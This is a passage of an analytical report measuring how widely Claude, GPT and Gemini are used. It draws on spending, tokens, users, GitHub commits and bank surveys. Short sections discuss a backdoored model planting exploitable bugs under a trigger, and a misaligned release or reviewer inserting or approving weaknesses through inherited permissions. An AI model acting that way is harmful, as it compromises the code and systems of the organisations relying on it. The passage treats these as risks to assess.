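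*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three estimates of the share of organisations that use any AI: 55.9% from Ramp for September, 19.8% from the US Census Bureau for a two-week period ending in early May, and nearly 90% from the consulting firm McKinsey. The Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses about recent use, while McKinsey surveys people in 97 countries, over a third of whom work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. These estimates could all be correct, but it would be a mistake to take Ramp's 44.8% as the share of all American firms that pay for Claude, since it is more than twice the Census figure for firms using any AI.

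The biggest problem with counting firms is that a firm with one subscription counts as much as one that runs thousands of agents. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses produce 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. On average, a firm in that group pays almost 400 times as much as a firm in the other 99%. The median firm that pays for AI spends $16.32 per employee per month, compared with $10,200 in the top 1%. The firms in the top 1% are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. In a sample of Ramp's size, 1% is about 850 firms, or about 480 if only the firms that pay for AI count. A few hundred similar companies could therefore reverse how the vendors rank on spending while hardly changing the share of firms that pay each vendor.

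### Tokens processed

Tokens measure the amount of text a model reads and writes. The most detailed public counts come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many vendors' models through a single API. Stripe, the payments company that has agreed to buy OpenRouter, says the service offers over 400 models from more than 80 providers. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, up from 5.4 trillion in the first week of December 2025.

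Open-weight models processed 78% of those tokens, and the most popular came from China. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to December 7, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens. The most used Claude model, Opus 5.5, processed 9.8 trillion, and the most used GPT model, GPT-6 Luna, processed 7.4 trillion. Gemini had no model in the top ten.

The ranking by spending on the same platform is quite different. Closed models, whose weights are private, still account for nearly three-quarters of spending, so their tokens cost about ten times as much on average as those of open models. The order among closed models can also change within days. Google's share of the combined spending on its own and Anthropic's models rose by more than 10 points in a week, to 51.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026).

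Tokens are a poor measure of work partly because agents read the same text repeatedly. At each step, the software usually sends the model all the earlier instructions, files and results. Suppose the bank's coding agent takes 40 steps to repair the payment routine and carries 50,000 tokens of code from step to step. It processes 2 million tokens to write a few dozen lines. Summarising a ministry's letter might take 3,500 tokens, so by token count the repair would equal about 570 letters. How fair that comparison is could vary widely with the repair. In October, requests on OpenRouter averaged 86,200 tokens from agents and about 3,500 from people.

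By November, the accounts that OpenRouter classifies as agents sent 79% of its tokens but only 21% of its requests. The token share may not be a reliable estimate of the acting footprint, because the classification depends on how an account behaves, for example how often it calls tools and how quickly it sends requests, and OpenRouter notes that a person could be supervising an agent closely.

OpenRouter's figures also lean towards cheap, open models and away from what large organisations buy directly. The platform suits developers who want to compare models or find the cheapest one. A large bank with its own contract with Anthropic or OpenAI has less reason to use it, and traffic under that contract wouldn't appear in the data. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that only 3.6% of its businesses used routing platforms like OpenRouter in August. In an earlier study of OpenRouter's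 data, Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026) found that roleplay made up 52% of the use of open-source models, a share that is presumably much lower at banks and ministries.

### Revenue and users

Unlike Ramp's data, Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* covers the whole world, including China. For the first quarter of 2026, the market research company puts Anthropic's share of language model revenue at 31.4% and OpenAI's at 29.0%. The next largest share, 12.1%, is presumably Google's. Microsoft has 7.2% and Tencent 4.8%.

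Revenue includes consumer subscriptions as well as business use, and it is counted under the company that bills the customer. Microsoft's Copilot has used OpenAI's models, so some of Microsoft's 7.2% probably belongs to the GPT family. The first-quarter estimate may also be well out of date already. YipitData (2026), which sells market data, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026.

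Any revenue share also depends on what counts as the market. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists four well-known totals for 2025, from Menlo's $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to the research firm Gartner's $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. A vendor with $10 billion in revenue would have 27% of the first market and 0.7% of the second.

User counts give yet another ranking. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot, April 2026* (2026) gives Meta 1.2 billion monthly users, OpenAI and Google 1 billion each, ByteDance 345 million and Alibaba 320 million. It doesn't list Claude separately. The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimates 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, according to The American Bazaar. The two estimates for Google differ by a third, probably because they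 count different products. OpenAI last published its own count in February, when it reported 900 million weekly users.

Counterpoint's total is more than 4.7 billion, which must count many people more than once, since plenty use two or three assistants. User counts also give equal weight to someone who asks for one recipe a month and someone who works with a model all day. Most importantly, they leave out people who don't know they're using a model, such as the civil servant with her letters.

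These biases favour families with popular free products. Meta has the most users in Counterpoint's data but only 1.4% of the revenue. Anthropic, by contrast, earns more than three times as much per user as its closest competitor. A similar gap appears even among phone users. The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds* reports revenue of $2.76 per Claude user in the US in May, compared with $1.74 for ChatGPT. User counts therefore understate Claude's share of work and probably overstate Meta's.

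### Concentrated by one measure, open by another

In the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for Menlo's shares of API spending, the three named vendors contribute

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The other 5% adds almost nothing to the index if many tiny suppliers share it and 25 points if one supplier has it all, so the index is between about 4,070 and 4,090. That is between the values for a market with two equal suppliers and one with three. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

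Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the same index from the tokens on OpenRouter on July 20, 2026, and got 1,149, about what nine equal suppliers would produce. The largest supplier had 19% of the tokens, and no other reached 16%. Akimitsu concludes that the market for models is the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain, well below the markets for advanced chips and some minerals, though he cautions that OpenRouter is one platform and doesn't cover the whole market.

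The two results differ in both the unit (dollars or tokens) and the buyers. Ramp's billing data help separate the effects of these differences because they include both dollars and tokens for the same customers.

| Measure | Claude | GPT | Gemini | HHI by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, Menlo, 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 4,070–4,090 |
| Token spending, Ramp, October | 60.5% | 35.1% | 1.9% | about 4,900 |
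| Tokens, Ramp, October | 59.8% | 37.2% | 1.3% | about 4,960 |
| Revenue, Counterpoint, early 2026 | 31.4% | 29.0% | 12.1% | about 2,070 |
| Users, Counterpoint, April | not listed | 21% | 21% | about 1,630 |

The market among Ramp's customers looks like a duopoly in both dollars and tokens, because they buy almost everything from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose average prices are similar. The unit matters far more on OpenRouter, where expensive closed models compete with very cheap open ones. But no change of unit would bring Ramp's token-based figure near 1,149. Most of the disagreement arises because businesses that buy directly choose mainly between two vendors, while developers on a routing platform spread their work much more widely.

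OpenRouter's December rankings and the weekly changes they list imply that DeepSeek's two leading models processed about 121 trillion tokens in the last week of November, nearly half of the platform's total. That share alone contributes more than 2,000 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which sums the squares of suppliers' market shares. The market had looked open in July, but by late November it was highly concentrated by the US standard, around a different model family. A high HHI shows that a few suppliers dominate one set of buyers, not that the same supplier dominates elsewhere. The index also can't be calculated from Ramp's shares of paying firms, because a firm that pays two vendors would count twice.

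### How fast the ranking changed

Menlo's figures go back furthest. Willison (2024) quotes its 2024 report, and The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) carries the press release for mid-2025.

| Menlo's estimate of the business market | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% |
| 2024 | 24% | 34% |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% |
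| Late 2026 | 55% | 31% |

The leader in 2023 had four times the share of the company that overtook it within two years. These rows are not fully comparable, since Menlo described the mid-2025 figures as shares of usage and the last two pairs as shares of API spending. The direction is still clear, although OpenAI's share has recovered a little since its low point. Google's share was less steady, at 20% in mid-2025 and 21% later that year before falling to 9%.

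Ramp's data show the same reversal later. Anthropic's share of paying firms was below 1% in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), and reached 14.3% by October 2025, when OpenAI's was 35.8%. Anthropic moved ahead in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, about nine months after it took the lead in Menlo's ranking. This lag is consistent with a few heavy users switching early and many light users following, but it could also reflect the different samples. Ramp changed how it tracks vendors in mid-2026, as its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains, so part of Anthropic's rise to 44.8% that October may come from better detection.

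In early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each lost about 4% of their business customers a month, and most of Anthropic's new customers already paid OpenAI, so Anthropic didn't grow mainly by taking customers from OpenAI. The number of firms Claude reached grew very quickly, while the number GPT reached stayed roughly flat. An estimate of either family's footprint based on year-old figures could therefore be badly wrong.

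### The best stand-in for reach

API spending is the closest measure of a model family's footprint. Unlike a count of firms or users, it rises when a customer gives a model more to do. It also includes payments by companies in the middle of a supply chain, such as a subcontractor that summarises a ministry's letters, although that work is counted under the subcontractor's sector instead of the ministry's. Its main error is in a known direction, since it overstates the footprint of families that charge more.

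Token counts tend to err the other way, so the two measures together can give a rough range when they cover the same buyers. For Ramp's customers the range is narrow, at about 60% for Claude and 35% to 37% for GPT. For OpenRouter's customers it is so wide that it is almost useless, with open-weight models at anywhere from a quarter to more than three-quarters of use.

The share of firms that pay for a model family is a better guide to how many organisations use it, whatever they use it for. That number matters because a fault or a hidden goal in the models might need only limited use in each organisation to cause harm. In Ramp's figures, GPT is well behind Claude in spending but almost level in the number of firms that pay for it.

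Both measures are more useful when applied to one sector at a time, because an economy-wide average mostly reflects the heaviest spenders. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, so a family's overall share of spending depends mainly on what those teams buy.

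## Software: how much code one family writes

Outsiders can count a model family's work more directly in software than in any other sector, because many coding agents leave their names in public records. Programmers keep code in repositories, which are project folders with a full history of changes, and anyone can read the public ones on the hosting site GitHub. Each saved change, called a commit, has an author, a date and a short message. A pull request proposes one or more commits for a project to accept, or "merge".

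Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to its commits, following a convention programmers use to credit each other. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) explains that the line also includes a model name, such as claude-opus-4, so it can identify the model as well as the product. The study collected 7.8 million of these commits from 185,517 authors over 13 months. Other agents' marks often give less information. For example, GitHub Copilot lets users choose a model, so its name on a pull request doesn't show which model family wrote the code.

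### Collecting and checking the traces

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: accounts that belong to an agent, set phrases in commit messages, tags that programmers add to their own names, and configuration files that give an agent its instructions. In the archive's October 2025 edition, the account search found 28,154 Claude Code commits. Searching for the phrases as well raised the count to 850,157, so a study that relied on accounts alone would have missed about 97% of these commits.

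They checked 495 of their matches by hand. The account matches were all correct. The phrase matches were correct 75% of the time in the 2025 edition and 90.5% in the next, and some of the errors among name tags came from people named Claude. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author names, and all 500 commits that the researchers inspected carried an agent's mark.

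False matches are therefore a fairly small problem, and missing work is a much bigger one. When Khosravani and Mockus compared their commits with a separate collection of pull requests, they found OpenAI's agent Codex in 814,522 pull requests but only 843 commits. Claude Code appeared in 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests. They attribute the gap to workflow. Codex's cloud service opens pull requests, and projects often accept these with a "squash merge", which combines all the commits into one and can delete the agent's name. Someone who counted only commits or only pull requests in 2025 would have concluded that either GPT or Claude wrote almost no public code.

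All these counts exclude private code, so they miss most of what banks and ministries write. Codex leaves no public mark when it runs on a programmer's own computer, and much of the editing in Cursor appears under the programmer's name. Users can also turn off the co-author line. *Agent or Human?* (2026) labels commits "human" when they have no known AI signature, and therefore warns that the label does not establish that nobody used AI.

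Style might help to identify unsigned work. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) trained a classifier on 41 features, such as description length and the number of comments in the code, from 33,580 pull requests. The classifier identified which of five agents had submitted each request, with an F1 score of 97.2% (F1 penalises both false matches and misses). The requests came from known agents, though, and an agent's style could change whenever its developer updates the model.

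### The latest counts

Claude Code's share of public commits rose from 0.7% in the week of September 29, 2025, to 4.5% in the week of March 16, 2026, according to AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026). All AI coding tools together accounted for about 5%.

The absolute numbers are less reliable. AI Focus counted 2.6 million Claude Code commits in that March week, while Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 in their archive for all of December to April. The archive lacks many recent commits and leaves out copied projects, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. The research group Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, put Claude Code at 11.5 million commits a week in late October and 3.8 million in late November, although its count of Claude Code's pull requests rose over the same month. The drop probably comes from the search method rather than a change in programmers'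 habits.

Pull requests are a better unit, since one request is roughly one task. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) gives these weekly counts for late October.

| Family | Agent | Marked pull requests | Share of the six agents' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Code | 1.6 million | 76% |
| GPT | Codex | 334,000 | 16% |
| Gemini | Jules | 27,000 | 1% |
| Several | Cursor, Copilot, Devin | 150,000 | 7% |

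In its newer counts, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) lists 1.9 million pull requests for Claude Code, 286,000 for Codex, 170 for Copilot's agent and 9 for Jules in the week of November 23. Copilot's agent had almost 13,000 a month earlier. Amplifying treats that decline as real, but Jules's count collapsed at the same time, which makes a measurement failure look much more likely.

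Amplifying sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests in late November to estimate each agent's share. Claude Code had marked 16.9% of them, and all other agents together had marked 0.9%. A full count for one day put Claude's share at 17.5%. The sample seems to understate GPT's share, because Codex's weekly count is about 15% of Claude Code's, which would be around 2.5% of all public pull requests. Scaling the October figures in the same way gives Gemini about 0.3%.

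These shares depend on which projects the count includes. In October, 30.1% of pull requests in the 32 programming languages that Amplifying tracks carried an agent's mark, compared with 17.8% in the late November sample and 32.5% in a sample that ended in late September. Claude clearly leads in all the recent data, but its exact share of public code is uncertain.

Projects that other software depends on have disclosed less AI use. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages. Commits that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The research firm RedMonk looked for fewer kinds of signal in fifteen large projects and found under 1% for the first half of 2026. These figures may matter more than the GitHub-wide ones for a family's reach into other sectors, because a bank is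 far more likely to run a popular package than a hobby project.

### The money in coding

Spending figures include private code. In November 2026, Menlo Ventures estimated companies' spending on AI coding tools at $34.0 billion. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) divides this into $24.0 billion (70%) for Claude Code and Codex together and $10.1 billion for independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition, the maker of Devin. Anthropic's and OpenAI's products accounted for only about $1 billion a year earlier. The independents also pay these two labs for models, so the labs' models probably do more than 70% of the paid work.

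Rojas writes that one of the two companies has pulled far ahead, but gives no coding figure for either. If they divided the $24 billion in the same proportion as Menlo's API spending, Claude Code would have about $15 billion and Codex about $9 billion, a ratio of less than two to one. In October, however, Claude Code had almost five times as many marked pull requests as Codex. Public traces therefore probably exaggerate Claude's lead over GPT, because Claude Code signs its work by default and Codex often doesn't.

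Coding's share of business AI spending may be falling. Kharazian notes that in October, engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending Ramp could assign to a department, but their spending had fallen from its summer high. Customer support had grown from 0.8% of the total in June to 13.3%. If this shift continues, a family's rank in coding will become a weaker guide to its overall rank.

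### Lasting code and live access

A model family can reach an organisation through code it wrote earlier or through its current access. Suppose the bank's coding agent uses Family A to repair the payment routine in March. The new routine runs every night without calling the model, and it keeps running if the bank cancels its contract. Other firms may copy the routine, so A's code can end up in organisations that have never used A. Such code often stays in place. Khosravani and Mockus found that programmers later reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects.

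This kind of reach gives a later version of the model little control over the code. A new release of A can't change the March code just because an older release wrote it. Anyone with the source code can read, test and replace it. A later version could exploit an accidental bug, but so could any other capable attacker, whichever family wrote the code.

The exception is a weakness that the earlier version planted on purpose. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model trained to insert exploitable bugs under a trigger condition kept doing so after safety training. Even then, the later version would need to find the weakness without any memory of the job in March. If the two releases have similar habits, the later one might look where the earlier one hid it, though this is speculation.

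Live access means the permissions that a later version of the model could use. These include reading and changing repositories, running tests, and starting the build system, which turns source code into a working program and sometimes releases it. When a vendor replaces the model behind a coding agent, the new model normally keeps the permissions the customer gave the old one. If the new release were misaligned, it could immediately act everywhere it had those permissions and add new weaknesses to code that would remain after its access ended.

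It is unclear how much of this access people supervise. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August, all from projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten "stars" (bookmarks from other users). A human reviewer other than the author had looked at 45.5% of them. The rate was 79.5% for GitHub Copilot, 44.4% for Claude Code and 32% for Codex. The samples are small, and the rates don't count reviews by programmers who read the agent's work themselves before merging it.

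Business data suggest closer supervision. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. But as one reader objected, an agent that handled every customer request alone would also be busiest on weekdays if customers wrote mostly on weekdays. The weekly pattern is decent evidence against agents that work around the clock, but it doesn't show whether anyone checks agents' work during the week.

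A model family can therefore write a large share of commits without controlling running systems. Merging a change into a public project doesn't install it anywhere, and a grid operator may take months to adopt the new version or never use the project. Much of the counted work is also outside sectors such as power and banking. Amplifying found that 36% of the agent pull requests it could classify by industry were in AI projects and only 6% in finance.

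### One family as author, reviewer and tester

The fact that people can inspect code is a safeguard only if the inspection catches what the author got wrong. GitHub Copilot's coding agent reviews its own changes with Copilot's review tool before a person sees them, according to a summary of GitHub's blog by Plushcap (2026). The same model family could also write the tests. Ghanem gives a simple model of the risk for one author and one reviewer. Let b be the chance that the author puts a flaw into a given piece of work, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all the work,

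share of work with an undetected flaw = average b × average t + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the author tends to fail on the same work as the reviewer. Suppose half of the bank's coding tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the author introduces a flaw 2% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws. On hard tasks, the figures are 18% and 50%. The averages are 10% and 30%, so independent failures would leave flaws in 3% of tasks. Flaws actually remain in (2% × 10% + 18% × 50%) / 2 = 4.6% of tasks, about 50% more.

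Some tasks are hard for everyone, so a reviewer from another model family would not remove the covariance completely. Ghanem argues that a shared family increases it, because a model tends to accept the same kinds of flaw it tends to write. Hiring an outside firm may not help if that firm uses the same model. An important standard for checking software defines independence by technical, managerial and financial separation, but the bank and its outside reviewer could meet all three conditions while both using Claude. Conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can independently check for the kinds of fault they cover.

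Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models from one family fail together when they write, defend and test code. Ghanem's model also covers only accidental failures. A misaligned reviewer could notice a planted weakness and approve it anyway, which would require the reviewer and the code's author to share a goal rather than a blind spot.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

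*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether programs written by different models fail on the same inputs. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people each wrote the same missile-defence program, this time using five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. The researchers kept the 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115.

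Changing vendors reduced shared failures only slightly. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent product failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) from different products. Many programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

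Combining programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. But the Codex programs that passed the initial tests had no failures, so in this case choosing the best product would have worked better than mixing several. The study covered only one task, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language.

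Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested code from twelve models, many of them small or fairly old, on 224 problems. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one program fails 3 of 10 tests and another fails 4, the expected number is 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2. On average, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance, rising to 72% on unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

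Programs from the same model overlapped most. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a majority vote among five programs would improve reliability if failures were independent, and measured how much of that improvement occurred. Groups of programs from more than one model achieved 44% of it, while groups from a single model achieved only 24%.

Yet the single-model groups were more reliable, probably because strong models supplied more of their programs. They solved 94% of problems completely, compared with 91% for the mixed groups. A bank that wants as few bugs as possible could therefore sensibly use one strong family for everything. If most banks chose the same family, they would have fewer bugs overall, but more of the remaining bugs would be the same at all of them.

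## Finance: reliance on a few model suppliers

Banks, insurers and asset managers keep most of their code private, so they leave few of the public traces that programmers leave on GitHub. But their regulators ask them about their suppliers and publish some of what they learn. The published results reveal much more about how far financial firms depend on outside suppliers than about which model family they use.

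### Mostly internal work, with people making the decisions

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Four of the five most common uses of AI were internal: process automation (79% of firms had at least a pilot), data visualisation and software engineering (75% each), and data and knowledge management (69%). The other was customer support (74%). These figures cover all kinds of AI. Fraud detection (57%) and credit risk modelling (54%) are older than language models, and much of that work probably still uses conventional machine learning. 71% of the firms used generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, and 52% had at least a pilot of AI agents.

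Some institutions have said publicly which family they use. Morgan Stanley gave its financial advisers an assistant built on GPT-4 in 2023, and the Spanish bank BBVA announced in December 2025 that it would extend ChatGPT to all 120,000 of its employees. In early 2026 the insurer Allianz announced a partnership with Anthropic that covered coding and claims work, and Goldman Sachs told CNBC that it was building agents on Claude for trade accounting and client checks. Deutsche Bank's research analysts have an assistant that uses Gemini. JPMorgan's internal platform offered models from both OpenAI and Anthropic by 2025, so a bank, like Cursor, may use more than one family.

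The best evidence on how much these models are allowed to do on their own comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a voluntary survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents.

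| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

The 46% is probably a better guide than the 2% (about two firms) to how many of these firms use models that take actions, because agents that follow predefined rules may also act without approval for each step. The 46% doesn't measure how much work the agents do.

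The limits on AI are tightest for tasks that move money. No more than 9% of the firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Suppliers already sell products with more autonomy than these firms allow. Half of the 143 AI vendors that answered the Cambridge survey's question on autonomy offered products that could act without prior approval, so a customer could let a model do more on its own by changing a setting in software it already has.

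### What the surveys count

Only some of the surveys name the companies that make the models. One is a tracker from Evident, which follows AI in banking. According to Digital Journal, the tracker records every use of AI that 50 large banks have publicly announced.

| Source | Sample and date | What it counts | Result | Names the model's developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 342 financial firms, October 2025 to January 2026 | Firms that use each developer's models | OpenAI 76%, Google 57%, Anthropic 35% | Yes |
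| The same survey | The 144 traditional institutions among them | The same | OpenAI 64%, Google 47%, Anthropic 24% | Yes |
| Evident | 50 large banks, end of 2025 | Announced uses that disclose a vendor | OpenAI about one-third, down from about half 18 months earlier | Yes |
| Bank of England and FCA | 196 UK firms, 2026 | AI systems from outside suppliers | 39% of all systems | No |

OpenAI's lead in the Cambridge survey may be out of date. In Ramp's data on American businesses, OpenAI was also well ahead in January 2026, but Anthropic overtook it in April. Evident's figures also show the banks it tracks moving towards Anthropic and Google by the end of 2025. Announcements are a weak measure of use, though, because banks and vendors choose what to publicise.

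Like Ramp's counts of paying firms, the Cambridge percentages don't show how much each firm uses a model. Most firms use more than one developer's models. The 325 firms that used any foundation model (a general-purpose model that firms can adapt to many tasks) mentioned the ten developers in the survey's main chart 896 times, an average of nearly three developers per firm. The sample also leans towards small firms. More than a third had fewer than about 50 employees, and only 5% had more than 50,000, so the results provide little evidence about the giant banks whose failure would do the most damage.

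In a commentary in the Cambridge report, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, write that five providers account for over 80% of the foundation models in use among respondents. The report's own counts suggest a lower figure. When regulators and AI vendors are included, the five most popular developers received about 68% of all mentions, or 77% without the "others" category. None of these figures measures how much work is done with each provider's models.

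In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among the systems that firms rated most important, the outside share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

These important systems fell from 16% of all AI systems to 7%, so important systems from outside suppliers fell from 5.6% of all AI systems (16% × 35%) to 3.7% (7% × 53%). But the number of important systems grew, and the share of them from outside suppliers rose from 35% to 53%, so the number from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half (53/35 = 1.51). Part of that growth could come from a change in who answered, and the regulators warn against direct comparisons between years.

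An outside supplier could be a small company that sells fraud detection and has never used a language model. Conversely, a bank that builds its own assistant on Claude might report it as an internal system. This may be common, since 63% of the firms in the Cambridge survey had internal workflows built on external foundation models. The 39% therefore can't be converted into a footprint for any one model family, or for all of them together.

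Wraight reports that 24% of the firms claimed deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and that 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor. One of these banks might therefore not find out if its records program switched from GPT to Gemini.

Concentration is easiest to see among cloud providers. DIGIT reports that the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships in the 2026 survey. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of all cloud providers reported, and the top three model providers for 44% of all model providers reported. Model supply was much less concentrated than cloud supply in 2024, but most of the growth in generative AI came later. Foundation models made up 17% of AI uses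 in the 2024 survey, while generative AI made up 56% of systems two years later.

### What the authorities are worried about

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, warned in November 2024 that dependence on a few outside suppliers could make AI a threat to financial stability. The Cambridge report connects that warning to OpenAI's lead among financial firms.

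The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) contain the most specific warning about shared models. The consortium, which advises the Bank, distinguishes dependence on a few critical vendors from the use of the same or similar models. Firms that lose a shared vendor all stop working at once, while firms that share a model can keep working and make the same mistakes. The consortium gave the example of several firms using the same models for coding and ending up with very similar programs. It also thought that correlated errors could arise between similar models from different vendors, in which case a bank that replaced Claude with GPT would be less protected than it expected. The experiments with missile-defence programs support this concern, since changing vendors reduced shared failures only slightly.

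The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, treats the growing capabilities of frontier AI as a financial stability issue. It finds that these capabilities are deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers", and that recent incidents showed how hard it is to align and control agents. In July, an FCA review led by Sheldon Mills reached a similar conclusion about retail finance. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the review expects agents to shift the risk from harm within one firm to harm across the system, because firms that share models and infrastructure may behave alike and fail together.

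These are judgements about what could happen, and the authorities have little data to check them against. The Cambridge survey found that only a small share of financial regulators collect data on dependence on third-party AI, and nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

### How a supplier becomes critical

The EU and the UK have each created a legal category for suppliers whose failure could damage the financial system. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers suppliers of information and communication technology. The UK's regime for "critical third parties" can cover other services too. Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the legal test is whether a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (HM Treasury, 2024).

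| Criterion | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dependent firms | How many financial firms use the supplier, how large their assets are, and how many of them are systemically important | How many firms use the supplier, and of what type |
| Importance of the function | Whether critical or important functions rely on it, directly or through subcontractors | How much its services matter to essential activities |
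| Ease of replacement | Whether real alternatives exist, and how costly and slow it would be to move | Absent from the statute's list, but regulators consider it when they recommend a supplier |

In the EU, financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. The three EU supervisors for banking, insurance and markets collected these registers before assessing which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, a supplier then has six weeks to object, and the law exempts some suppliers, including purely domestic ones and those that serve only their own corporate group. In the UK, the Treasury consults the regulators and then decides which suppliers are critical.

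The EU's first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports. The others include telecoms companies, consultancies and sellers of financial data. In July 2026, the UK designated its first four companies, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which are all cloud and technology companies, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

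Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is a partial exception because the designated company, Google Cloud, also sells access to Gemini, though the designation applies to the whole supplier and not to a specific model. Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud also host Claude, so their designation covers some of Claude's infrastructure without making Anthropic a critical supplier.

Wraight notes that UK oversight of critical third parties is limited to resilience. A supervisor could require Amazon to show that its cloud service would survive a power failure, but the service could meet that requirement and still deliver the same wrong answer from Claude to thousands of banks.

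The lists may grow. Morgan Lewis' *EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) notes that the EU supervisors will update their list every year and that some companies not on it arguably already meet the criteria. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) describes the British designations as a rolling programme, with more to follow. According to PYMNTS, Parliament's Treasury Committee has urged the government to designate major AI providers as well as cloud companies.

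### Using the criteria to measure footprint

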